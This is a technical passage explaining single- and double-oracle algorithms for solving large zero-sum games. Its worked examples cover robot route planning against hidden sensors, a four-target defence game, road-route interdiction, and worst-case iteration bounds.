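Solving the subproblem doesn't require a general linear-programming solver. If moves always succeed, Dijkstra's algorithm can find the cheapest route on the map of expected costs. If outcomes are random, value iteration can recompute each state's cost from the costs of its possible successors until the costs converge. The main algorithm then needs the policy's visit frequencies, which for a fixed route are a list of the moves along it.

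Multiplying f by C gives the k numbers in the cut, which are the policy's expected costs under each placement. The master problem uses no other information from the map, so with 32 placements it has 33 variables however many cells the map has.

The complete procedure is as follows.

1. Start with any mixture q, such as the uniform one, and no policies.
2. Call the planner to find the robot's best policy against q, and add its cut to the master problem.
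3. Solve the master problem to get the next q, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the planner returns a policy that is already in the master problem, or when the gap between the bounds is small enough.

McMahan and colleagues call this the Single Oracle algorithm because only the robot has a best-response oracle. The algorithm must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies, though McMahan notes that it could take exponentially many iterations in the worst case.

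### Two bounds and the robot's mixture

Let V be the value of the game, which is the maximum of θ(q) over all mixtures q. The cost of the planner's best response to any trial mixture q is θ(q), so it is a lower bound on V. The master problem limits the robot to the policies found so far. Having fewer options cannot lower the robot's cost, so the master's optimal value is an upper bound on V. The bounds are reversed from the capacity problem because the master problem now maximises.

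The paper reverses another sign in its argument for the bounds. It states that θ(q) ≥ f′·Cq for every policy f′, but the inequality should be ≤ because θ(q) is the lowest of these costs. It also states that V ≤ f·Cq′ for every mixture q′. This is wrong because a policy's cost against some mixtures can be well below V, and only its cost against the worst mixture is guaranteed to be an upper bound. Neither error affects the algorithm.

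The last q is the opponent's mixed strategy, and the dual variables of the master problem (6) give the robot's. The master problem is the column player's linear program for a small game whose rows are the policies found so far, so its dual variables, one weight pᵢ for each cut, form a mixed strategy over those policies. The master's value is this strategy's worst-case cost over all placements. The robot can therefore guarantee a cost no higher than the upper bound, even if the algorithm stops early. To execute the strategy, the robot can draw one policy at the start or convert the average frequencies Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ into a single stochastic policy.

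The planner's last output is a best response to the final q, but it can't replace this mixture because a robot that always followed it would be predictable.

Gilles and Vladimirsky use the same information differently. They also call a planner for the best path against a mixture of observer positions, and the path's costs under the individual positions give the slope of θ at that mixture. They then move the mixture a short way uphill and back to the nearest valid probability distribution, instead of collecting cuts in a master problem. This finds the observer's mixture without solving any linear programs, but it produces no dual variables, so they have to assemble the evader's mixture afterwards with a heuristic.

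### Four targets, with one oracle

In the four-target game, the defender plays the robot's role and the attacker plays the opponent's. A policy is a choice of target to guard, so the planner only compares four expected losses. The master problem contains all four attacks from the start, with probabilities q₁ to q₄ of attacking the targets worth 10, 8, 5 and 2.

Against a uniform attack, the defender does best to guard the target worth 10, for an expected loss of 3.75. The first cut is therefore θ ≤ 8q₂ + 5q₃ + 2q₄. With only this cut in the master problem, the attacker does best to always attack the target worth 8, and the upper bound is 8.

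The defender's best response to that attack is to guard the target worth 8, which loses nothing. The new cut is θ ≤ 10q₁ + 5q₃ + 2q₄. The attacker now does best by attacking the unguarded target worth 5, so the upper bound falls to 5. Mixing the two most valuable targets would earn only 40/9, or about 4.44. The defender responds by guarding the target worth 5, and with this third cut, the solution to the master problem is the equilibrium.

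| Iteration | Trial attack mixture | Guard added | Lower bound at this trial | Upper bound after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 10 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 80/17 |
| 4 | (4/17, 5/17, 8/17, 0) | none | 80/17 | 80/17 |

At the fourth trial, each of the three guards loses 80/17, so the oracle can return any of them and the algorithm stops. The dual variables of the three cuts are 9/17, 7/17 and 1/17, which form the defender's equilibrium mixture. The guard at the target worth 2 never enters the master problem.

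The upper bound never rises, because each cut permanently removes some of the attacker's apparent options. The lower bound can rise or fall. It is the value of θ at the latest trial mixture, which is optimal for the master problem, and the master problem includes only the guards found so far. For example, always attacking the target worth 8 works well against a guard who never leaves the target worth 10, but it earns nothing once the guard can move. In this run, the highest lower bound so far stays at 3.75 until the last step.

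Stabilisation can reduce these jumps here too. Wang and Khir (2026), in *Learning to Control Stabilization in Column Generation*, study smoothing, which calls the oracle at a weighted average of the master's latest solution and an earlier point. If we average each of the second and third trials equally with the uniform mixture, the oracle finds the same guards, and the lower bounds are 2.125 and 2.5 instead of 0. But smoothing does not save an iteration here, because averaging at the fourth trial gives a bound of only 4.23 and no new guard, and proving optimality then takes another call at the master's own mixture.

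### What the robot may not observe

The method depends on the robot learning nothing about the costs while it moves. It may observe its position, but not whether a sensor is watching it. Otherwise, it could look down a corridor and turn back if it found a sensor there, so its route would depend on where the sensors were placed.

If the robot could observe costs, planning would become a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the active cost vector is a hidden state and each observed cost gives information about it. Benders decomposition would still apply. A plan with frequencies fⱼ under placement j has expected cost Σⱼ qⱼ(fⱼ·cⱼ), which is still linear in q, so the plan still gives a valid cut. But the oracle would have to search over plans that depend on everything the robot has observed. McMahan and colleagues point out that such problems are hard to solve, whereas the version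 without observations takes polynomial time. Their algorithm still returns a plan when the robot can observe costs, but that plan may be worse than one that includes checking for sensors. McMahan's thesis later allows limited observations, for example at a fixed number of places or times.

The assumption is reasonable when the sensors are undetectable. McMahan and colleagues argue that it also holds when the robot can detect a sensor only after it has lost. In that second case, however, f·c may overstate the danger of a route on which a sensor would see the robot several times, because it counts every sighting even though the robot loses at the first.

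A robot that observes nothing has the same expected cost whether the opponent draws one placement from the mixture q for the whole journey or makes a new draw at every step. In McMahan and colleagues' example, a guard has many fixed cameras but only one video monitor. The guard can switch the monitor at random with probabilities q, and the robot's best plan does not change. Gilles and Vladimirsky add a third interpretation, in which q divides a fixed surveillance budget among the positions.

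### Too many placements for the master problem

The single-oracle method works well when the list of cost vectors is short, as in the laser tag hall, which has 32. In another example from McMahan and colleagues, three judges assess a welding robot on speed, power use and precision, and any of them can eliminate it. Each judge's preferences form one cost vector, and the master problem needs only four variables, one for each judge plus θ, to find the policy whose worst score is as good as possible.

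Now suppose that the opponent places two sensors among 100 possible sites, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. If a cell costs the same whether one sensor or both can see it, the cost of a pair is not the sum of the two sensors' costs, so each pair needs its own cost vector and its own variable in the master problem. If the costs did add up, the master problem could instead use 100 variables, one for the probability that each site has a sensor.

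On the finest laser tag grid, 32 cost vectors took about 236 megabytes, so 4,950 vectors would take about 36 gigabytes. The computer used in 2003 had half a gigabyte of memory. A modern workstation could hold 4,950 vectors, but five sensors can be placed in more than 75 million ways, and the cost vectors for those placements would fill over 500 terabytes. The planner can search a huge set of routes without listing them, but the master problem must list every placement, including those a sensible opponent would never use.

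## Two oracles: growing both players' strategy sets

If the opponent also has an oracle, sensor placements can be added to the game one at a time, as routes already are. This oracle is a routine that takes the robot's mixture and returns the placement that maximizes the robot's expected cost. McMahan and colleagues call the method with an oracle for each player the Double Oracle algorithm, and they state it for any matrix game.

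### The procedure

The algorithm keeps a set of rows and a set of columns, which together define the restricted game. Each set can start with a single arbitrary strategy. Each iteration solves the restricted game, usually by linear programming, and then calls both oracles on the resulting mixtures. The oracles search the full game. Below, M(p, q) is the expected payment when the row player uses mixture p and the column player uses mixture q, and ε is the largest acceptable gap.

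```
Rows ← {any row};  Columns ← {any column}
best_lower ← −∞;  best_upper ← +∞
repeat
    (p, q) ← equilibrium of the game restricted to Rows and Columns
    r ← row player's best response to q, from all rows
    c ← column player's best response to p, from all columns
    lower ← M(r, q);  upper ← M(p, c)
    if lower > best_lower:  best_lower ← lower, and keep this q
    if upper < best_upper:  best_upper ← upper, and keep this p
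    if best_upper − best_lower ≤ ε:  return the kept p and q
    add r to Rows and c to Columns
```

As with any pair of mixtures, the two best responses bound the value of the game from below and above. The stopping test in the 2003 paper compares the bounds from the latest iteration. The version above instead keeps the best lower and upper bounds found so far, as McMahan does in his thesis. The example below shows why this matters.

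In iteration t, the restricted game has at most t rows and t columns, so a run of 50 iterations never solves a game larger than 50 by 50, whatever the size of the full matrix. Adding a row requires only one new payoff for each existing column, and adding a column requires only one for each existing row.

In the four-target game, a defender and an attacker who each responded to the other's latest move ended up in a cycle. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping every strategy found so far and computing how to mix them. Fictitious play, an older method, also avoids the cycle and needs the same two oracles, but each player responds to the plain average of everything the opponent has played. McMahan describes how these averages eventually converge to an equilibrium. Fictitious play never solves a restricted game, but a bad early choice stays in the average, and its weight shrinks only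 as more rounds are played.

### Why it ends at an equilibrium

The algorithm converges to a minimax equilibrium of the full game (Theorem 1 of the 2003 paper). The proof has three steps and assumes finitely many strategies, exact oracles, and an exact solver for the restricted game.

Only finitely many iterations can add a new strategy, because there are finitely many rows and columns. At worst, the sets grow until they contain every row and column, and the restricted game is then the full game. So the run must either stop or reach an iteration in which both oracles return strategies already in the sets.

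Let v be the value of the restricted game in such an iteration, so that M(p, q) = v. Because q is optimal in the restricted game, its payoff is at least v against every row in the set, including r, so M(r, q) ≥ v. But r is also a best response to q among all rows, so M(r, q) ≤ M(p, q) = v. The lower bound M(r, q) is therefore v. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that the upper bound is also v, so the gap is zero.

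When the bounds meet at v, both mixtures are optimal. If the row player uses p, their expected loss is at most v, whatever the column player does. Any other mixture p′ has an expected loss of at least v against q, so its worst case is no better than that of p. Hence p is a minimax strategy. Similarly, q guarantees the column player an expected gain of at least v, and no other mixture guarantees more, because none gains more than v on average against p. The value of the full game is therefore v, even though the algorithm may not have examined most of the matrix.

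McMahan and colleagues give two stopping rules: stop when both players' best responses are already in their strategy sets, or stop when the gap is at most ε. The second rule is safer, even when ε is zero, because an oracle may return a new strategy that is only as good as those already in the set. The algorithm would then continue under the first rule even though it had already solved the game, but it would stop under the second.

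Stopping early still gives a guarantee. The gap in any one iteration splits into two parts,

upper − lower = (upper − v) + (v − lower).

The first part is how much the column player could gain by switching from q to a best response, and the second is how much the row player could reduce its loss by switching from p to a best response. Neither part can be negative, so if the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-DO*, prove this guarantee for any starting strategies. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, give a correct but looser bound of 2ε for the same stopping rule.

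### Missing variables and missing constraints

The row player's linear program for the restricted game omits most of the variables and constraints of the full game's program. When the row oracle returns a new strategy, the program gains a variable, as in column generation. When the column oracle returns one, the program gains a constraint, as in Benders decomposition. In the column player's program, the dual, a new column adds a variable and a new row adds a constraint. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) presents the double oracle algorithm in these terms, as column and constraint generation applied to game matrices. If the column set contains every column from the start, the algorithm only has to generate rows and reduces to the single-oracle method.

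The row oracle finds the missing variable that would help most, and the first part of the gap, v − lower, is that variable's profit, in the same sense as the profit of the paper mill's new cutting pattern. The column oracle finds the missing constraint that the current solution violates most, and the other part, upper − v, is the size of the violation. When no missing variable is profitable and no missing constraint is violated, the solution to the small program also solves the large one.

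But the two kinds of omission shift v in opposite directions. Missing rows make it too high, because the row player has fewer ways to reduce its loss, and missing columns make it too low, because the row player faces fewer threats. The single-oracle master problem lacks only rows, so its value is an upper bound that falls steadily towards the true value. The double oracle's restricted game usually lacks both rows and columns, so its value can be above or below the true value and can move in either direction. The algorithm therefore needs the oracles to supply both bounds.

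There is no standard stabilised method for this case either. McMahan notes that cutting-plane and bundle methods use only one player's oracle when applied directly to a game, and he describes his double oracle work as a first step towards adapting their techniques.

### Four targets, with two oracles

In the four-target game, the defender starts with only one strategy, guarding the target worth 10, and the attacker starts with only one, attacking that target. In the table, each target's label is its worth.

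| Iteration | Guards | Attacks | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | attack on 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10, 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | guard at 8 |
| 3 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 40/9 | 40/9 | 5 | attack on 5 |
| 4 | 10, 8 | 10, 8, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | guard at 5 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 5 | 10, 8, 5 | 80/17 | 80/17 | 80/17 | none |

The first restricted game has one entry, an attack on a guarded target, so its value is 0. The defender already guards the attacked target, but the attacker's best response to this fixed guard is to attack the unguarded target worth 8. Adding that attack raises the restricted game's value to 8, because the defender still has only one guard position. The defender's oracle then returns the position that guards the target worth 8.

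In the third iteration, both players can mix. The defender guards the targets worth 10 and 8 with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, the attacker hits them with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9, and the value is 40/9, or about 4.44. The defender has no better reply in the full game, so the lower bound equals the restricted value. The attacker does have a better reply, because the defender's strategy set does not yet include guarding the target worth 5. Adding an attack on that target raises the restricted value to 5, and the attacker then uses only that attack. Once the defender's set includes guarding that target, both bounds equal 80/17 and the algorithm stops at the equilibrium found earlier.

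The restricted value starts at 0, then moves to 8, 4.44, 5 and finally 4.71, which is the true value. Each step here adds a single row or column, and the restricted value rises when an attack is added and falls when a guard is added. Because it moves above and below the true value, the restricted value alone gives little indication of how close the run is to finishing.

Calling only the attacker's oracle would also give a misleading result at the fourth iteration. The attacker cannot improve on 5, so the upper bound equals the restricted value and the solution seems final, but the defender could cut the loss to 0 by guarding the target worth 5. Wang and colleagues measured how often checking only the attacker's side leads to wrongly accepting a solution. They used inspection games with 560 strategies per player and started the restricted game with strategies proposed by a trained model. The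 false-acceptance rate was 36% with one model and 9% with another.

The gaps in the five iterations are 8, 8, 0.56, 5 and 0. The gap grows in the fourth iteration because the lower bound falls from 40/9 to 0. If the algorithm keeps the attack mixture from the third iteration, it still has a guarantee of 40/9. Pairing that mixture with any defence that holds the loss to 5 gives a gap of 5/9. The best bounds can come from different iterations because each guarantee depends on only one player's mixture.

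*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an even smaller example, in which both players get worse at once. Both have the same three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. If both players start with the first strategy, each could gain 1 by switching to the second, so the gap is 2. After both add the second strategy, they play it all the time in the restricted equilibrium, because it beats the only alternative. Each could now gain 2 by switching to the third, so the gap grows to 4.

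The strategies found so far already allow a smaller gap. A player who used the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 would lose at most 2/3 on average, which would make the gap 4/3. But the restricted game gives no reason to mix this way, because it doesn't yet include the opposing strategy that the mix guards against. If the run had to stop after two iterations, the starting strategies would be a better choice than the latest ones.

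In the four-target run, the double oracle algorithm never adds the guard at the target worth 2 or the attack on it. The same would be true for any number of other targets worth less than 80/17. Adding 996 such targets, for a total of 1,000, would increase the matrix from 16 entries to a million without changing any line of the table. The oracles would have to search longer lists, but the restricted games would still have at most three rows and three columns, whereas the single-oracle method's master problem would have 1,001 variables. On the original four targets, the single-oracle method took four iterations and the double oracle algorithm took five, because the single-oracle method had all the attacks from the start.

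### A worse start, and how to choose a better one

The proof works for any starting strategies, but the number of iterations depends on them. Suppose that both players start with the target worth 2. The attacker's best response is the target worth 10, the defender then moves a guard there, the attacker switches to the target worth 8, and so on. The values of the restricted games are 0, 10, 1.67, 8, 4.44, 5 and finally 4.71, after seven iterations. By then, all four guards and all four attacks are in the restricted game, so the last linear program is the one for the full matrix, and solving the six smaller ones first was unnecessary.

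That is the longest possible run in a game this size. Every iteration except the last adds at least one strategy, so the number of iterations that add something cannot exceed the number of strategies missing at the start, as Wang and colleagues state. Here the game has four rows and four columns, and the run starts with one of each, so six are missing. Bošanský and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, the total number of rows and columns, to conclude that the algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the matrix, but this guarantee is of little practical use when the matrix has 10²⁸ entries.

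The guarantee holds for any starting strategies, so the user can begin with a larger set that seems likely to matter. Bošanský and colleagues suggest choosing this set using domain knowledge. Wang and colleagues train a model to choose it for a defender who must solve many related games, with the same possible inspections and attacks but different target values and costs. In their largest tests, the defender inspects 3 of 40 targets and the attacker hits 3, so each player has 9,880 strategies. The model learns which strategies proved useful in earlier runs and proposes 50 per player for each new game.

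They then allowed three rounds of additions and counted how many of 150 test games reached a gap within 5% of the payoff scale. With the model's proposals, 90.7% did, against 52.7% with a hand-written rule that also proposed 50 strategies per player. On a smaller version with 30 targets, the figures were 88% and 74%, and an ordinary start succeeded in only 0.7% of games, though it also began with fewer strategies. With up to ten rounds, every test game in both versions reached that gap from the model's proposals. Training also takes time, and generating the earlier runs for the 40-target version took almost five minutes, so the method may not save time on a single game. Poor proposals cannot make the final answer wrong, because the oracles still search all 9,880 strategies for each player before the algorithm accepts a solution.

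### The laser tag experiments

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the laser tag hall, dividing the same map into grids with cells from 10 to 50 centimetres wide. The row oracle is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, run on the map of expected costs. The column oracle uses a deliberately naive method that computes the expected cost of the robot's mixture under every sensor placement and picks the placement with the highest cost.

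For comparison, they also ran the commercial solver CPLEX on program (4), the linear program for the whole game. All times are averages over five runs on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program (s) | Double oracle (s) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
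| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

On problem E, the double oracle algorithm took 18 seconds and the direct solution took almost two and a half hours, 476 times as long. McMahan's thesis gives the tolerance as 0.005, which is more than accurate enough for a problem where a single straight move costs 1 and a sensor adds at least 10 to the cost of a cell.

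Problems A, D and G have the same number of placements on increasingly fine grids, and the double oracle takes 15, 14 and 15 iterations to solve them. G's grid has 25 times as many cells as A's, and the double oracle takes 22 times as long on it. This is roughly what one would expect if each iteration consists mostly of one pass over the map, and the row oracle did take 90% or more of the running time. On the coarsest grid, going from 32 to 328 placements roughly tripled the number of iterations, to 47. Those iterations can add at most 47 of the 328 placements, or about one in seven.

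CPLEX ran short of physical memory, which McMahan and colleagues say partly explains the especially lopsided results on C, D and E. The ratios of 30 and 12 on A and B are fairer, and they still support the paper's claim of a speed-up of at least an order of magnitude. The reported times for the oracle methods leave out the overhead of calling CPLEX from a Java program once per iteration. McMahan and colleagues argue that a different implementation would avoid this overhead, but they do not report how large it was.

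More importantly, the comparison is between a general linear-programming solver and an algorithm built for shortest paths. The paper calls program (4) almost an ordinary planning problem, and the decomposition lets Dijkstra's algorithm do most of the computation. The single-oracle method shares this advantage, and it also outperformed the direct linear program by a wide margin. The experiments with CPLEX are therefore good evidence for separating the planning from the game, but they show little about the value of the second oracle.

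The double oracle algorithm was faster than the single-oracle method on all seven problems, which supports adding the second oracle. Its lead was greatest where there were many placements. This is a little surprising, because its column oracle just tried every placement in turn.

McMahan and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm's built-in tendency to produce mixtures with small support. A placement that never enters the restricted game has probability zero, so the algorithm can build the map of expected costs without that placement's full cost vector. In problem G, at most 15 of the 32 placements can have entered the restricted game, and 15 vectors would take about 110 megabytes, compared with 236 for all 32. The column oracle must also consider the other placements, but it needs their costs only along the routes in the robot's current mixture. The explanation fits the results,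 but it remains an inference because the paper gives neither support sizes nor iteration counts for the single-oracle runs.

McMahan and colleagues also warn that the algorithm will be slower than solving the game directly if it ends up adding every row and column, as it did in the seven-iteration run above, but they expect this to be rare in practice. In the laser tag hall, for example, many routes take the robot far out of its way, and some contain loops. A programmer could try to delete such routes beforehand, but the algorithm leaves them out without anyone having to identify them.

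The case of two sensors with 4,950 possible placements motivated the second oracle, but the largest experiment has only 328 placements. The naive oracle lists all of them in every iteration, which is still feasible at that size. McMahan and colleagues suggest a faster oracle for pairs of sensors whose views overlap little. It would evaluate each sensor separately and use the results to bound the cost of a pair, but they do not test it.

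### Routes on real road maps

Černý and colleagues solve a modern version of the path problem in which both players have too many strategies to list. A driver chooses a route between two places, and an opponent with a limited budget chooses which road segments to attack. Using an attacked segment adds 3 to the driver's cost if the segment is a bridge and 1 otherwise. The US Office of Naval Research helped design the model, which has to run on low-power devices.

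Both oracles use standard algorithms. The driver's oracle is A* search, as for the robot. The opponent's best response is a knapsack problem, like the search for a new pattern in the paper mill. Each road segment is an item whose weight is the cost of attacking it and whose value is the penalty times the probability that the driver uses it. The paper's formula for the value also includes the segment's ordinary travel cost, but it shouldn't, because the driver incurs that cost with or without an attack.

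The tests use street maps of Southern California and the Donetsk region in Ukraine. The results below are for the largest of the six budgets, with a gap tolerance of 0.1.

| Route | Junctions | Road segments | Iterations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 5,730 | 18,110 | 49 | 2.7 |
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 10,440 | 28,316 | 99 | 8.8 |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 56,410 | 158,676 | 140 | 84.1 |

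On the last map, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose six segments, although the budget rules some of them out. The restricted game never held more than about 140 attack plans. Černý and colleagues also estimate that a driver using the equilibrium mixture would get through 29% of the time, compared with 1.56% for a driver who always took the fastest route.

Runs took more iterations against stronger opponents. On the Ukrainian map, the number rose from 19 with the smallest budget to 49 with the largest. All of these counts are consistent with Zhang and Sandholm's description of tens or hundreds of iterations as typical in practice, even for enormous games, although they also construct games in which the number is exponential.

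## How many iterations: small supports, worst cases and the range of skill

The double oracle algorithm can finish quickly only if a small set of strategies is enough to play the full game well and the oracles find those strategies early. Small sets are always enough for an approximate equilibrium, but finding them can be hard. In some games, a single strategy per player is enough, but the algorithm still takes exponentially many iterations to find it.

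### How many strategies an equilibrium needs

Every game has an exact equilibrium in which neither support is larger than the shorter side of the matrix. If a game has m rows and n columns, with m larger than n, the row player's linear program has m + 1 variables, which are the m probabilities and the ceiling z. It has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where at least m + 1 constraints hold with equality. One of these requires the probabilities to sum to 1, and at most n are column constraints. The rest have the form xᵢ ≥ 0, so at least m − n rows have probability zero and the row player's support has at most n rows. The column player's support also has at most n elements, because there are only n columns.

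In the laser tag hall, where the opponent has 32 placements, the robot therefore never needs to mix more than 32 routes, however fine the grid is. But the bound doesn't help when both players have too many strategies to list, as in the checkpoint game on 20 junctions, where the shorter side of the matrix has 2 billion entries.

Players who accept a small loss need far fewer strategies. Althöfer, and separately Lipton and Young, proved in 1994 that each player in an N × N game has a mixture within ε of optimal with a support of order log N/ε² (recounted in Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026, *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*). The proof uses random sampling. We scale the payments to lie between 0 and 1, draw k rows from the row player's optimal mixture, allowing repeats, and play each draw with probability 1/k. Against any one column, the payment is an average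 of k random numbers whose expected value is at most the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that it exceeds the value by more than ε is at most e^(−2kε²). The chance that this happens against at least one of n columns is therefore at most n·e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1 once k exceeds ln n/(2ε²). So some set of k draws keeps the payment at most ε above the value against every column.

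In the checkpoint game, with ε at a tenth of the payoff range, about 2,170 of the 2 billion placements are enough for the defender, and about 1,070 of the 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes are enough for the attacker. Squaring the number of routes would only double the defender's figure. Reducing ε to a hundredth of the range, however, would multiply both figures by 100. Soleymani and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Klein and Young that some games require supports of order log N/ε², so no general theorem can give a much smaller bound.

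In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied equilibrium supports in games that people play. They sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly by running tree-search programs at different strengths, and included some programs designed to lose. They computed an equilibrium of the sampled game, removed the strategies in its support as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the clusters are largest at middling skill and shrink towards the top. The main exception is Blotto, a game devised for theory in which players divide troops among battlefields, where the clusters keep growing with skill.

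This evidence is encouraging but limited. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that differ in behaviour, so a sample of 1,000 can easily miss ones that would change the equilibrium. A small support at the top is also expected for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four because, by backward induction, any finite game with alternating moves, no chance and no hidden information has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The result is more informative for games like StarCraft, where players cannot see everything.

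### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm's main example is a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. For n = 4, the column player's payoffs are as follows.

| Row player picks | Column picks 0 | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 | Column picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
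| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players pick the highest number. Suppose the double oracle algorithm starts with both players at 0. Any higher number beats 0, but 1 beats it by the most, so both oracles return 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players pick 1, and both oracles return 2. This repeats for every number, so the run takes n iterations and adds every strategy in the game.

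Until the last iteration, each player could gain 2 by moving up one number, so the gap stays at 4, the largest possible when payments lie between −2 and 2. It drops to zero only in the last iteration, so it cannot be used to measure progress. Keeping the best bounds found so far does not help, because they do not improve before the last iteration either.

A random start does not help much either. A best response is never more than one above the highest number in the opponent's mixture, because any number higher than that wins only 1 every time. The highest number found so far can therefore rise by at most one per iteration. With probability about 1/4, both starting numbers are in the lower half, and the run then needs at least about n/2 iterations. Zhang and Sandholm also state in their theorem that the restricted equilibrium is unique in every iteration. This is true if both players start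 with the same number, but if they start at 0 and 10 in a larger game, the third restricted game has several equilibria. The lower bound still holds, because the highest number rises by at most one whichever equilibrium the solver picks.

The exponential bound comes from a compact way of playing the game with n numbers. Needing n iterations would not be alarming if the n strategies were simply listed. In the compact version, each player chooses k binary digits, one per round, without seeing the other's, and the digits spell out a number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. Comparing the numbers requires only the difference between the digits read so far, which doubles each round and then changes by −1, 0 or 1. A difference of 2 or more can never shrink back to 1, so the game can end there. A difference of 1 stays at 1 only if the leading player chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, as when 1000 meets 0111. Three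 continuing states per round are therefore enough, for differences of −1, 0 and 1.

With k = 30, the game has fewer than 100 states and more than a billion strategies per player. Starting from 0, the double oracle algorithm takes 2³⁰ iterations to find the optimal strategy for both players, which is to choose 1 in every round. If both players' initial sets contain that strategy, the algorithm stops in the first iteration.

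### Guess the string, and what the other examples assume

Zhang and Sandholm also give a game that is slow to solve for a less worrying reason. One player picks a string of k binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The picker earns 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly among all 2ᵏ strings, so any method that adds one strategy at a time needs exponentially many iterations to find it.

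The algorithm can reach an approximate solution much sooner. When both players have the same t strings, each mixes them uniformly. The picker could gain 2/t by switching to a new string, which the guesser never guesses, and the guesser could gain nothing by switching, so the gap is 2/t. The picker's oracle adds a new string, the guesser's oracle adds the same string in the next iteration, and the gap falls to 2/(t + 1). A gap of 0.01 therefore takes about 400 iterations, whether k is 30 or 300. In general, Zhang and Sandholm put the number of iterations needed for a gap of ε at order 1/ε.

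But this count depends on how the picker's oracle breaks ties. After the picker adds a new string, many unused strings are just as good against the guesser. If the oracle returns an unused string every time, the picker always has a string that the guesser lacks. The picker then plays it with certainty in the restricted game, the guesser's best response matches it, and the gap stays at 2 until no unused strings are left. The order-1/ε figure holds if the algorithm only adds responses that improve on the current payoff.

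Ties between best responses matter in two more of Zhang and Sandholm's examples. In the weak bigger-number game, the higher number wins 1, whatever the margin. Any higher number is a best response, so the run is slow only if the oracle happens to return the next number up. This version has the advantage that the players can see the state of the game. The first differing digit settles the result, so while play continues, each player knows that all the digits so far have matched.

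The last example is an ordinary game tree. Chance picks one of k situations, both players see it, each makes one binary choice, and the game ends. In the first situation they play matching pennies, which player 1 wins if the choices match. In all the others, player 1 wins unless player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1. A simple solution is for both players to mix evenly in the first situation and choose 1 in the others. But a strategy must specify a choice for every situation, so each player has 2ᵏ strategies. With the worst starting strategies and ties broken in the worst way, the algorithm adds about half of them.

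The table lists the four zero-sum results. In each, the game has on the order of k states and the number of iterations is exponential in k.

| Game | Players see the state | Starting strategies | Ties | Smallest equilibrium support | Slow for any gap below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Yes | Any | Any | 2ᵏ | Order 2⁻ᵏ |
| Bigger number | No | Random | Any | 1 | A constant |
| Weak bigger number | Yes | Random | Worst best responses | 1 | A constant |
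| Game tree with k situations | Yes | Worst case | Worst best responses and worst restricted equilibria | 2 | Order 1/k |

The bigger-number game is the strongest of these results because it doesn't depend on unlucky tie-breaking or a large equilibrium. The game-tree result is the most fragile. It relies on adding best responses that gain player 2 nothing, so it fails if the algorithm adds only responses that improve the payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether such a rule guarantees a polynomial number of iterations in game trees. Variants that add moves instead of whole strategies already have polynomial bounds there.

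### Choosing a different mixture

Calling the oracles on something other than the restricted equilibrium does not solve the problem in general if the choice is based only on the payoffs in the restricted game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any such rule and any N, there is an N × N game in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

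The construction adds strategies to the game one at a time. Each step computes the mixture that the rule would pick. If another strategy is needed, its payoffs are chosen so that it is a best response to that mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy already in the game. The last strategy added therefore beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium on its own, and the rule finds it last. Farkas' lemma, a result on linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable payoffs exist at each step.

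Zhang and colleagues also show that in some of these slow games, a different choice of mixtures reaches an equilibrium with a support of size S in at most S + 2 iterations. But choosing those mixtures requires knowing payoffs outside the restricted game, which are hard to get in a large game. No choice of mixtures speeds up the bigger-number game, because the best response to any mixture of numbers up to t is at most t + 1.

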